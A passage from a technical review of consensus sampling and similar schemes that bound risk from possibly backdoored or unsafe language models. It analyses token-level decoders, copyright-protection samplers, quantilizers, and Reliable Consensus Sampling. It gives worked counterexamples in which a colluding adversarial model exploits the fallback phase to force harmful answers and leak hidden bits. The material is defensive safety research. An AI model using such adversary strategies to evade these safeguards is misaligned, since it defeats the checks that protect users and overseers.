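With s raised to 3, the sampler for the panel with one badly trained model instead returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, only one of which was bad. When k = 4 and s = 3, g(y) leaves out only the largest probability, so an answer can pass if any two models assign it about the same probability. The three well-trained models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so their probabilities were often close. Independently built models would probably overlap less. The result also depends on three of the four models being safe.

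A separate test used five models trained on different portions of bad medical advice and one trained on sound advice, and again required all six to agree. The sampler returned 89 of 320 medical answers, and two of those were bad. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the four-model test, which may partly explain why more of them got through.

### Raising the overlap without losing the bound

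The easiest way to get overlap is to ask for less text. For a yes-or-no question, models that agree on the answer necessarily overlap. If one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also expect overlap for tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas or the identification of a fact, and the command classifications in the work by Narang and colleagues support this. Unfortunately, the hidden harms that motivate the method, such as secret messages, fit more easily in a long program than in a one-word answer.

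Another approach is to make the models more alike, for example by running one model under several system instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. This raises overlap but reduces diversity. Models from different companies with different training methods are less likely to share a fault, but they are less likely to phrase an answer the same way. Copies of one model overlap well, but they may all have the same backdoor.

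Kalai and colleagues also suggest steering all the models towards a canonical distribution, a common standard for how to answer each prompt. A small, weak model could supply it, on the theory that such a model is unlikely to hide sophisticated harms. They sketch several ways for large models to contribute:

- The large models write short hints, and the small model writes the answer.
- The large models also act as gatekeepers that check the small model's answer at the end.
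- The small model's distribution is restricted to answers that pass some test of validity, such as correct proofs of a theorem.
- Developers train the large models to stay close to the small one while meeting other goals.

These are proposals without experiments. They also trade capability for overlap. A hint that specifies very little leaves the small model to find the answer, while a detailed hint reduces the overlap again and gives an unsafe model more influence over the text. Restricting the small model to valid proofs is simple to define, but sampling from the restricted distribution is hard if the model almost never finds a proof by itself.

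If overlap stays low, the operator can loosen the acceptance rule. Kalai and colleagues add a slack parameter L and multiply the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. The risk factor becomes 2^L × R, and an answer can leak L more bits. In the 500-token example, L = 5 raises the chance of success per round from 0.0066 to as much as 0.21. At that rate, three rounds are enough to bring abstention down to 50%. The guaranteed factor is then 32 × 3 = 96, hardly better than the 105 for plain consensus sampling, so the main benefit of slack is to cut computation from 105 generations to 3.

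Vyas and colleagues use a similar parameter, a threshold of k bits (again unrelated to the number of models). Their sampler draws answers from a model trained on all the data until it accepts one. It accepts an answer only if the answer's probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each half-model. The risk factor is 2^k divided by the chance of acceptance per draw. Lowering the threshold reduces both 2^k and the chance of acceptance, which have opposite effects on the risk factor. They suggest setting the threshold so that half of all draws are accepted, which adds one bit to the bound.

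The argument for a large L is that the worst case is too pessimistic. An adversary who doesn't know the safe models' probabilities may be unable to exploit the slack, and Kalai and colleagues point to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, where systems often leak much less than the theorems allow. But this argument relies on an assumption about the adversary, and the method was appealing because it didn't need one. At 0.99 per token, a text of 4,600 tokens needs about 66 bits of slack, which is almost enough to leak the whole 67-bit credit card number from the image experiment.

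### Agreement one token at a time

Narang and colleagues look for agreement at each token instead of comparing whole answers. In their minimum rule, every model computes its probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far. The decoder takes the smallest probability for each token across the models, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from the result. If the models disagree about a word, the decoder can avoid that word without discarding the whole answer.

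They also have a base-relative rule, which compares each fine-tuned model with the original model they all started from. If every fine-tuned model has moved a token's probability in the same direction, the decoder applies the smallest of the changes. Otherwise it keeps the original probability. With two fine-tuned models, this amounts to taking the median of the three models' probabilities. Consensus sampling grew from the same idea, which this rule applies to tokens.

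On the models with the planted words, where whole-answer consensus returned nothing, the minimum rule answered all 320 requests without producing a planted word. In 305 of them, it also kept a harmless behaviour that both models had learned, which was to end with a joke. In the medical panels, the base-relative rule answered every question and gave 3, 4 and 3 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three badly trained models respectively. The minimum rule gave 8, 13 and 13. Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on text from these decoders, which preserved most of their behaviour while using only the compute needed to run a single model.

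The token-level decoder comes with no theorem that bounds the risk of a whole answer, because it rescales the minimum probabilities to sum to one. In one illustration, two models give three possible tokens the probabilities 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 and 0.15, 0.05, 0.80. The minimums are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, which rescale to about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. The first token ends up with a probability of about 0.38, although neither model gave it more than 0.15. If that token begins a harmful answer, the combination is more dangerous than either model alone. Consensus sampling would turn the missing probability into abstention instead of redistributing it among the tokens.

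The effect compounds over many tokens. If the minimums add up to 0.9 at each step, rescaling can multiply the probability of a 500-token answer by more than 10²², so a bound proved this way is too loose to be useful. The optimality theorem also applies to any decoder that answers every request. In the 500-token example, such a decoder has a worst-case factor of at least 1 / 0.0066, or about 150. The good results in the medical panels show that these models were far from the worst case. Narang and colleagues say they haven't tested sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule.

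Token-level agreement has practical problems too. The minimum rule treats different wording as disagreement, so it kept only 5 of 128 jokes when one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". Counting continuations with similar meanings as support for each other raised this to 111. A provider's interface can also remove overlap, because many services return probabilities for only a few likely tokens or set those of unlikely tokens to zero. Two differently instructed copies of Kimi K2.6, accessed in this way, often had no listed token in common, and the minimum rule abstained on 22% of simple questions about a favourite animal.

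Deciding each token separately has another weakness, which earlier work on copyright exposed. Vyas and colleagues suggested a token-by-token version of their algorithm because the whole-answer version was impractical to compute. But a model that is reproducing a memorised text gives each next word a probability close to 1, and a rule based only on the next word may let it reproduce a long passage.

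Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, deal with this by keeping track of the text so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, raises each of the two models' next-token probabilities to a power, multiplies the results, and adjusts the powers at every step. If the text so far is much more probable under one model, that model gets less weight. They prove a balancing property, under which either the next token makes the text's expected log-probability equal under the two models, or the decoder draws it from the less dominant model alone. A passage that only one model has memorised quickly becomes much more probable under that model, and the decoder then steers away from the passage. In this respect CP-Fuse is closer to whole-answer consensus, which also favours texts that are about equally likely under both models.

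To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues split each of several datasets in two and trained a model on each half for 50 passes, so that the models memorised their data. They then measured the longest verbatim match in each output and averaged the worst 5%. For abstracts of mathematics papers, the memorising models copied about 1,400 to 1,570 characters. The token-by-token version of the algorithm by Vyas and colleagues copied 163 to 342, and CP-Fuse copied 49 to 56. The quality of stories and code stayed about the same.

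The balancing property concerns averages at each step, so it doesn't limit the probability of any particular answer. It also depends on splitting the data so that no protected work is in both halves. In the attack that Abad and colleagues tried, users supplied the opening of a memorised story to get the rest. Neither of the two models was deceptive, whereas consensus sampling allows for unsafe models that are.

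## Reliable Consensus Sampling: a risk bound without abstention

A consensus sampler that runs out of rounds returns nothing, and for long answers this can happen almost every time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a preprint that Yu Cui and colleagues posted on 31 December 2025, proposes returning one of the rejected candidates instead. They call the method Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS) and claim to prove that it never abstains yet still has a "controllable risk threshold". Their proof has a gap, and the bound they claim is false.

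### The case for always answering

People use groups of models for mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming, and a sampler doesn't help with these tasks when it returns nothing. Cui and colleagues therefore ask for liveness as well as safety. The term comes from the theory of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate even though some may fail. A system has liveness if it always has some chance of eventually delivering what someone requested. Cui and colleagues accept that the delivered answer may be risky.

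Their adversary comes from the same theory, in which a Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including conspiring with others. Cui and colleagues let an adversary take complete control of a minority of the models and choose their output distributions. They also want the system to hold up in practice if enough safe models become unsafe that half the group is unsafe, but they don't require a theorem for that case.

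They argue that ordinary consensus sampling handles collusion among unsafe models poorly. If those models give a good answer almost no probability, the s smallest probabilities assigned to that answer shrink, and so does its chance of acceptance. A harmful answer can then be more likely to be accepted than a good one. They are right, but the attack doesn't break the bound proved by Kalai and colleagues, which holds whatever the unsafe models do. The attack mostly causes the algorithm to abstain, so their objection is really that it returns fewer answers.

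How much an abstention matters depends on what the operator does next, such as passing the request to a person or to one trusted model, or telling the user that no answer is available. With any fallback, the total risk is the risk of the sampling rounds plus the abstention rate times the fallback's risk. RCS has a built-in fallback, so its safety depends on how risky that fallback is and how often the sampler needs it.

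### Choosing among rejected answers

RCS runs the same R rounds as consensus sampling but keeps each rejected candidate and its chance of acceptance. If every round ends in rejection, RCS enters what Cui and colleagues call the trace phase.

1. Rank the rejected candidates by their chance of acceptance and keep the top s, or all of them if R is no larger than s.
2. For each remaining candidate, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it.
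3. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

Summing only the k − s largest probabilities is meant to keep an unsafe model from blocking a good answer by giving it zero probability, since the sum ignores the s smallest values. But consensus sampling avoids relying on these largest probabilities because as many as k − s models can be unsafe, and those models can supply the whole sum. If they all put their entire probability on the same harmful answer, that answer gets the highest possible score.

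The earlier example with three answers shows how much this matters. Two of the three models are safe, with s = 2 and R = 3. The trace-phase figures here are new calculations, not taken from the preprint.

| Answer | Chance of acceptance | Largest probability | Share of rejected draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 68.2% | 0.600 | 23% |
| b | 75.0% | 0.499 | 17% |
| u (unsafe) | 0.3% | 0.900 | 60% |

The sampler draws u in 30% of rounds, but u makes up 60% of the rejected draws because the sampler accepts most of the good answers and rejects nearly every u. Any fallback that chooses from the rejected draws therefore starts with a higher share of u than the models produced.

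With three rejected candidates, step 1 removes the one with the lowest chance of acceptance. If only one candidate is u, step 1 removes it. If two or three are u, at least one remains, and step 3 selects u because its probability, 0.900, is the largest in the table. This happens in about 65% of trace phases (counting repeated draws separately).

All three rounds fail 12.5% of the time, so the trace phase adds about 8.1 percentage points to the risk. RCS has a risk of about 8.2% in this example, compared with 0.175% for consensus sampling. This is a fairly favourable case, because the safe models overlap by 0.9 and have an average risk of only 0.1%.

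### The claimed bound and its proof

Cui and colleagues claim that the risk of RCS is at most k times the average risk of the s safe models, plus a negligible term. In the example, this bound would be 0.3% plus the negligible term. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, published in the ACL *Findings* volume, they still claim a controllable risk threshold and the complete elimination of abstention. There seems to be no published reply.

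The proof splits the risk in two.

1. The sampling rounds are the same as in consensus sampling, so they contribute at most R times the safe models' average risk.
2. The trace phase starts with probability (1 − Z)^R. It contributes this probability times the chance that it returns a harmful answer.
3. If R is at most k, the factor R in step 1 can become k.
4. Since Z is positive and R grows with a security parameter, the contribution in step 2 is negligible.

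Steps 1 and 2 correctly bound the risk by the consensus sampling bound plus the abstention rate times the risk of the trace phase. Step 3 is also correct, but step 4 has a problem.

In cryptography, a quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows. For an encryption scheme, the parameter might be the length of the key, which a designer can increase for more security. Here the parameter controls the number of rounds. Extra rounds make (1 − Z)^R shrink exponentially, but the rate depends on Z, which the operator doesn't choose and which can be positive but very small, such as one in a million.

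R has to be about 4.6 / Z for the trace phase to start in at most 1% of runs, which is about 460 rounds for Z = 0.01 and 46,000 for Z = 0.0001. Step 3 allows no more rounds than there are models, so the operator would need at least 460 or 46,000 models. Dropping step 3 removes this requirement, but the safe models' risk is then multiplied by R again.

The argument that Z is positive is also faulty, though this matters less. Cui and colleagues argue that the number of models that give an answer a positive probability must be at least s minus the number of unsafe models. But an answer contributes to Z only if more than k − s models give it a positive probability. With three models and s = 2, their argument guarantees only one such model, but two are required. Z is normally positive anyway, because ordinary language models usually give every possible token at least a minute probability, but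 knowing that it is positive doesn't help much.

Since the risk of consensus sampling never exceeds the reference risk divided by Z, a correct bound is that the total risk is at most this figure plus (1 − Z)^R. With Z = 0.5 and R = 20, the bound is twice the reference risk plus about one in a million. This is a good guarantee, but at these settings ordinary consensus sampling abstains only about once in a million requests, so the trace phase is hardly needed. As the overlap falls, an operator needs the trace phase more often and the bound becomes weaker.

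### Counterexamples

The counterexamples below are also new calculations. The first has three models, with s = 2 and R = 2, which is within the range Cui and colleagues allow.

The two safe models never give a harmful answer. They share one answer, c, and each gives it with probability 10⁻⁶. Each spreads the rest of its probability over answers that no other model gives. The third model belongs to the adversary and always gives the harmful answer u. The safe models' average risk is zero, so the claimed bound is zero plus a negligible term.

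1. The three probabilities for c are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ and 0, and the two smallest have a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Every other answer has a probability of zero under at least two models, so it adds nothing to Z. Z is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is positive, as the proof requires.
2. Both rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)², or about 0.999999. RCS almost always enters the trace phase.
3. Since R and s are both 2, both rejected candidates reach the final choice. Since k − s = 1, a candidate's score is just its largest probability. This is 1 for u and less than 1 for every other answer, so RCS returns u whenever at least one of the candidates is u.
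4. Each draw is u with probability 1/3. The chance that neither of two draws is u is 4/9, so RCS returns u with probability about 5/9, or 56%. (The exact figure is lower by a third of 10⁻⁶.)

In this case RCS is considerably worse than using no safety scheme, because picking a model at random and returning its answer would produce u only a third of the time.

Two safe models can easily have very low overlap when answers are long. At a similarity of 0.99 per token, the figure used earlier for two models that differ slightly, the overlap falls to one in a million or less by about 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand words of English. Low overlap is therefore weak grounds for objecting that the pair isn't "reasonable", a condition that Cui and colleagues place on the distributions of safe models but don't define.

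Changing the rule for choosing among the rejects doesn't solve the problem. Suppose step 3 returned the candidate with the smallest sum instead of the largest. The risk in the example would fall to 1/9, because both candidates would have to be u. But the adversary could then spread its probability over a huge number of harmful answers, so that each had a smaller sum than any safe answer, and the risk would return to 5/9.

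No rule can work here, because nearly every candidate has a positive probability under only one of the three models. Whatever the rule, at least one model must supply about a third or more of the returned answers, and we can't tell from the probabilities whether that model is safe. If it is unsafe and all the answers that only it can produce are harmful, the risk is at least about a third, even though the other two models have a risk of zero. The only way to avoid this is to abstain or to keep drawing until c appears.

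Waiting for c takes about two million rounds on average, and it breaks the claimed bound in a different way. Cui and colleagues write that the bound of k times the safe models' average risk still holds as R grows without limit. With unlimited rounds, the sampler in the example always returns c, the only answer that two models share. If c is harmful, the safe models' average risk is one in a million and the claimed bound is three in a million, but the actual risk is 100%.

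The optimality theorem of Kalai and colleagues predicts this. Any scheme that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, which is two million here, so no such scheme can achieve a factor of k = 3.

The claim can also fail when the safe models overlap heavily. Suppose that a group has s safe models, all identical and harmless, and s − 1 unsafe models that always give u. The safe models spread their probability over many answers. Z is then at its lower limit, the overlap divided by s, which is only 1/s even though the safe models overlap completely.

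| Models | Safe models | Trace phase starts | Risk of RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 5 | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| 99 | 50 | 13.5% | 7.3% |

The table sets R equal to the number of models, the largest value that step 3 of the proof allows. As the number of models grows, the number of rounds increases but Z shrinks at the same rate, so the risk approaches about 6.8%. According to the claimed theorem, it should become negligible.

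### What the experiments measured

Cui and colleagues compared RCS with consensus sampling in simulations with 8,000 repeated runs. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. They perturbed the safe distributions to create the unsafe models' distributions. They set s to just over half the number of models, reasoning that an operator wouldn't know how many were safe.

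Their main measure is the "safe rate", the share of final answers that came from a safe model. They chose it to avoid relying on a judge model, whose verdicts nobody can prove correct. They ran tests with a minority of unsafe models, with half the models unsafe, and with unsafe models that collude.

| Test | RCS: safe model | RCS: unsafe model | Consensus: safe model | Consensus: unsafe model | Consensus: abstains |
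|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe | 82.88% | 17.12% | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Half unsafe | 81.49% | 18.51% | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Collusion | 67.90% | 32.10% | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |

The figures for unsafe models follow by subtraction, which is valid only if the safe rate is a share of all runs. Abstentions must count in that total, because Cui and colleagues explain that frequent abstention reduces the safe rate of consensus sampling. Their definition of the rate, the proportion of "final responses", could be read as excluding abstentions.

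Averaged over the three tests, the safe rate is 77.42% for RCS and 12.56% for consensus sampling. Most of the difference comes from runs in which consensus sampling returned nothing. The risk bounds count those runs as safe. RCS returned an answer from an unsafe model in 17.1% of runs when the unsafe models were a minority and in 32.1% under collusion, compared with 7.8% and 15.6% for consensus sampling. By this measure, RCS was about twice as risky in both tests.

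Counting only returned answers reverses the comparison in favor of RCS. Of the answers that consensus sampling returned, 28% came from unsafe models in the minority test and 91% under collusion. For RCS, which always answers, the shares are still 17% and 32%. A user who needs an answer could reasonably prefer RCS on these numbers.

But an answer from an unsafe model can be harmless. Suppose that two safe models each give a harmless answer a probability of 0.01, and an unsafe model gives it 0.98. Consensus sampling rarely accepts this answer, and when it does, the unsafe model has nearly always drawn it. The safe rate then counts the harmless answer as a failure. It would also count a harmful answer drawn from a safe model as a success. Cui and colleagues didn't measure the probability of a harmful answer, either for RCS or for the safe models, so the experiments can't confirm a bound that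 relates these probabilities.

They do provide evidence about the gap in the proof. Because both methods run the same sampling rounds, RCS enters the trace phase whenever consensus sampling would have abstained. The abstention rates in the table (72%, 73% and 83%) therefore also estimate how often the trace phase starts. They are estimates of (1 − Z)^R, averaged over the settings tested. This factor was supposed to make the extra term negligible, but it was between 0.7 and 0.85 in the experiments.

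The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how often the trace phase chose well. Subtracting the safe answers that the sampling rounds would have returned anyway leaves the safe answers that the trace phase added. By this estimate, the trace phase picked an answer from a safe model about 87% of the time with a minority of unsafe models, 91% with half the models unsafe and 80% under collusion. Choosing a model at random would give about 50% when half are unsafe, so the rule helped against these adversaries.

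This is probably because Cui and colleagues made the unsafe distributions by perturbing the safe ones. If the perturbation lowered or scattered the probabilities of the unsafe models' answers, candidates with a large sum would mostly have come from safe models. An adversary who knew the rule would instead put all its probability on one harmful answer, as in the counterexamples. The preprint reports no test against an adversary designed to exploit the trace phase.

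In their simulations, Cui and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of models, the safe rate often peaked at a middle value of the security parameter, and they couldn't explain why. In one of the collusion tests, it peaked at 8, which corresponds to nine rounds because R was one more than the parameter. Much smaller and much larger values did worse.

Based on the numbers above, the peak may arise because the trace phase has few candidates to choose from when there are very few rounds, while with many rounds the sampler accepts more answers before the trace phase can start. In these simulations, the accepted answers came from unsafe models more often than the trace phase's choices did. If so, the peak partly reflects how the safe rate counts answers, and it doesn't necessarily mean that extra rounds make harmful answers more likely.

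RCS was no slower than consensus sampling. Ranking the candidates takes very little time compared with generating them, since the models have already computed the necessary probabilities. Average latency was 8% lower for RCS, but this is presumably noise, because RCS does the same work as consensus sampling and more.

### Feedback, scores and a coin flip

Cui and colleagues propose several variants, including a feedback version, F-RCS, which records which model gave each returned answer the highest probability. If someone later judges the answer unsafe, the system excludes that model from sampling on similar prompts. They develop the idea through an analogy with quantum entanglement, but the algorithm uses no quantum theory. In their simulations, about 90% of the models F-RCS identified as unsafe really were unsafe.

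F-RCS needs someone who can recognise harm after the fact, so it can't help with hidden messages that nobody ever discovers. It can also exclude the wrong model, because a benign model that writes a program with an exploitable bug may well give that program a higher probability than any other model does. Cui and colleagues point out that models must not be able to deny or alter the probabilities they reported, and suggest recording these on a blockchain.

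Another variant is for services that don't reveal probabilities. Each model instead scores how strongly it supports each candidate. This would make the method easier to use, but it removes the basis of the proof. An unsafe model could report any score, which has the same effect as misreporting its probabilities.

The coin-flip version differs only when all R rounds fail, in which case it abstains with probability one half and otherwise enters the trace phase. This makes RCS safer in terms of the risk bound, because it halves the trace phase's contribution. In the counterexample with three models and two rounds, the risk falls from 56% to 28%, and the sampler abstains in half of all runs. Cui and colleagues describe the coin flip as giving up some safety for efficiency, which makes sense if abstention counts as a failure, as it does in the safe rate.

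## Reference risk: what the bound is measured against

In the first counterexample to RCS, the safe models never gave the harmful answer, yet the scheme returned it 56% of the time. A valid relative bound rules this out because it limits the probability of every answer relative to its probability under a reference. The protection this gives depends on how safe the reference is, and the reasons for trusting the reference differ between schemes.

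### The inequality behind relative bounds

P(y) is the probability that a scheme returns the answer y, and Q(y) is the reference's probability of the same answer. The earlier proofs showed that P(y) ≤ F × Q(y) for every y, where F is a fixed factor. Summing over the unsafe set U then gave P(U) ≤ F × Q(U). If harm comes in degrees, we can multiply both sides of the first inequality by the loss for y before summing over all answers. As long as no loss is negative, the scheme's expected loss is at most F times the reference's.

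This bound holds for every possible unsafe set U only if the scheme keeps each individual answer within the limit. If it exceeded the limit on one answer, the bound would fail when U contained just that answer.

The inequality also applies to good answers. If U is the set of correct solutions to a hard problem, the scheme finds one at most F times as often as the reference does. For example, if the reference succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and F = 10, the scheme succeeds at most once in 1,000. So a scheme can be useful only if either F is small and the reference gives good answers itself, or F is huge and the reference gives harmful answers far more rarely than good ones.

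| Scheme | Reference | Factor F |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, for choosing actions | Base distribution of actions | 1/q |
| CP-Δ, for copyright | Model trained without the protected work | 1 / overlap |
| CP-k, for copyright | Model trained without the protected work | 2^k / acceptance rate |
| VALID, for staying on one subject | Small model trained on that subject | 2^(cN) × T |
| Consensus sampling | Average of the s safest models | R |

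### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. Quantilizers address the danger of pursuing an incomplete goal too hard. The paper's abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the system looks for the most profitable plan, it might well find one that causes a crash.

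A quantilizer optimizes less hard.

1. Start with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans that human traders would make.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions, up to a fraction q of the total base probability.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Step 4 divides the probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by q.

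Suppose one base plan in 100,000 would cause a crash. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the most profitable 1% of plans, and its risk is at most 100 × 0.00001 = 0.1%. The risk equals this bound if every plan that causes a crash is in the top 1%, which is quite possible if crashes are profitable for whoever starts them. If crashes had nothing to do with profit, the risk would stay at one in 100,000.

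A similar bound holds for the common practice of drawing n answers from a language model and returning the one with the highest score. F is at most n, because an answer can't be returned unless at least one of the n draws produced it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks where a trusted reference distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It also describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the trading example, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ceiling on risk from 0.1% to 1%, but it also makes the average plan more profitable, and the operator would see the higher profits long before seeing a crash.

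The base distribution's risk is hard to measure when it is small. If someone checks 1,000 base plans and finds no crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which gives a ceiling of 30% when q = 0.01. Confirming the 0.1% ceiling takes about 300,000 base plans without a crash. Testing the quantilizer's own choices would take only about 3,000, because their crash rate wouldn't have to be multiplied by 100.

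The relative bound doesn't reduce the testing needed, but it helps when there is already good evidence about the reference, such as a long record of what human traders have done. However, a model trained to imitate traders has a different distribution from the traders themselves, and the two may differ most on rare plans, for which the model had few training examples.

*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound treats "launch a program that maximizes profit" as a single action, whose risk includes any harm the program does afterwards. If the base distribution contains such actions, its risk may be much higher than the traders' ordinary record suggests.

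### Models that never saw the work

Vyas and colleagues have a better reason to trust their reference, because it is a model that never had access to the protected work. Their two algorithms, CP-Δ and CP-k, are designed to stay close to such a model.

CP-Δ combines two models trained on separate halves of the data. Its strict version is the algorithm described earlier, which takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer and divides by the overlap.

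The other version of CP-Δ multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales by dividing by the sum of these square roots, the Bhattacharyya coefficient. This version limits the average number of bits by which the combined model exceeds the reference, which is a weaker guarantee. A model could make 1% of its outputs 2^100 times as probable as the reference does and still average only about 1 bit. To get a bound on risk, Vyas and colleagues also assume that the excess is rarely far from its average, and they add to the bound the probability δ that it is. If δ is 0.001, the bound can't go below 0.1%, however safe the reference is.

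CP-k, the sampler with a threshold of k bits, draws answers from a model p, such as one trained on all the data, until it gets an answer y for which p(y) is at most 2^k times y's probability under each half-model. If it accepts a fraction ν of draws, it outputs each acceptable answer y with probability p(y) / ν, which is at most 2^k / ν times y's probability under whichever half-model is the reference.

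The bound divides by ν because the scheme always answers. With k = 3 and ν = 0.01, the factor is 8 / 0.01 = 800. Stopping after 10 draws would reduce it to 80, but the scheme would then abstain about 90% of the time.

In their image experiment, Vyas and colleagues set k to 500 and accepted 96.5% of draws. None of 2,000 pictures from the resulting model copied either protected image. The bound on reproducing a particular picture exactly is below 2^−7000, despite the very large factor of about 2^501, because a typical picture in this collection has a probability of roughly 2^−7680 under a good model.

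This calculation covers only exact copies. Each picture has 3,072 colour values. Changing each value by at most one step gives 3^3072, or about 2^4869, pictures that would look the same. If all of them had the probability of a typical picture, the bound for the whole set would still be only about 2^−2310. With changes of up to four steps, there are about 2^9738 pictures, and their bounds add up to more than 1.

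The cut-off at 500 worked in practice because the log-ratios that CP-k tests fell into two clearly separate groups, one for copies and one for other pictures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ratio can identify memorized pictures, but it doesn't test the bound.

For language, Vyas and colleagues trained models of 125 million and 350 million parameters and applied CP-Δ one token at a time. In the larger models, the strict version's average allowance per token was about 7% of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. As a rough guide, a passage with probability 2^−1000 under the reference could then rise to about 2^−930. This increase by a factor of 2^70 is harmless only because the reference is so unlikely to copy a long passage. If a reference gives dangerous advice once in a million answers, any allowance above 20 bits puts the bound above 1, so it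 guarantees nothing.

### Copying from a description

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can meet these guarantees and still output verbatim copies. One proof uses CP-Δ with an artificial training method, which trains an ordinary model and also builds a table linking a description of each work's ideas to the work's full text. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the text, and otherwise it answers normally. Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so a user may freely type such a description.

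Suppose the first half of the data contains a children's book and the second half doesn't. Given a description of the book's ideas, the model trained on the first half returns the whole book with probability 1. The model trained on the second half might give the book a probability of 10^−300, since an ordinary language model gives every text a nonzero probability.

1. The smaller probability is 10^−300 for the book and zero for everything else, because the first model never gives any other answer to this prompt.
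2. The overlap is therefore 10^−300.
3. CP-Δ divides by the overlap, so the combined model returns the book with probability 1.

The inequality still holds, but the factor is 10^300 and the reference's probability is 10^−300, so the upper bound is only 1. The factor depends on the prompt and becomes enormous exactly where the first model has memorized something. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would almost always abstain on the same two models. Cohen notes that CP-k, which has no limit on draws, can fail to terminate on a version of this example.

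Cohen also proves that a model can meet the definition with a small fixed k on every prompt and still reveal its training data over many prompts. He says the definition does provide protection for a single prompt chosen independently of the training data.

Real models don't contain Cohen's table, but they can memorize training data. Cohen reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models protected by a variant of CP-k. One draw produced an infringing picture 0.4% of the time when the prompt was the original caption of a protected picture. Prompts optimized for the attack raised this to 8.5%. The variant accepted a fixed share of draws instead of fixing k, so the theorem for CP-k doesn't directly apply. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

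The reference can also fail because the data are hard to separate. Removing a book from the data may still leave parts of it in quotations, parodies and fan sites. Vyas and colleagues suggest training a safe model on carefully checked data that is free of copyright or properly licensed. Cohen objects that a licensed parody can contain protected passages from the original, which the model may then reproduce without a licence.

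Cohen also quotes a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that a person accused of copying can't defend themselves by saying they would have copied the work from somewhere else. He agrees that once copying has occurred, closeness to a model that had no access to the work is no defence, so any protection has to come from making it rare for outputs to resemble the work.

Cohen's alternative is to compare everything a user does, including all their prompts and edits, with what would have happened in a clean room. The term comes from reverse engineering, where a team builds a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. In his version, the user works with a model trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. If the chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, the chance in reality must be at most κ.

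Differential privacy is one way to meet this standard. It ensures that removing one item from the training data can change the probability of any outcome, including anything the user eventually produces with the trained model, by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. This is the shared inequality with F = e^ε, the clean room as the reference, and δ added. Cohen also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, the total chance of copying is at most (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

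With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk therefore needs a β of about 3 × 10^−9. Cohen gives 10^−6 for this example, which seems to omit the factor of e^5 and would make the bound greater than 1. The difference matters because he conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^−6 or 10^−9, and this example requires a β close to the stricter value.

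Smaller datasets are more promising. With ε = 1 and 20,000 works, a 1% risk requires β to be about 2 × 10^−7. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch is hopeless.

The reference risk now depends partly on the user. A person who has read a book may steer a model towards it without noticing, and nobody, including that person, can check β. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can keep β low, beyond the fact that they avoid copying in everyday life. He suggests a liability rule that doesn't require measuring β, under which the provider pays for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data.

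### A guide that knows only one subject

VALID, Emde and colleagues' scheme for keeping a chatbot on topic, also relies on what a model hasn't learned. It accepts an answer y of N tokens only if the general model's probability for y is at most 2^(cN) times G(y), the guide model's probability for y. With at most T draws, the probability of returning y is therefore at most 2^(cN) × T × G(y) for every prompt.

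The allowance grows with length because even an on-topic answer is usually less probable under the small guide than under the general model, and the gap widens with each token. In an example by Emde and colleagues, the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 on topic and 0.01 off topic. The general model's probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's on topic and 10 times off topic, so an allowance of a factor of 4 per token accepts the on-topic answers and rejects the off-topic ones.

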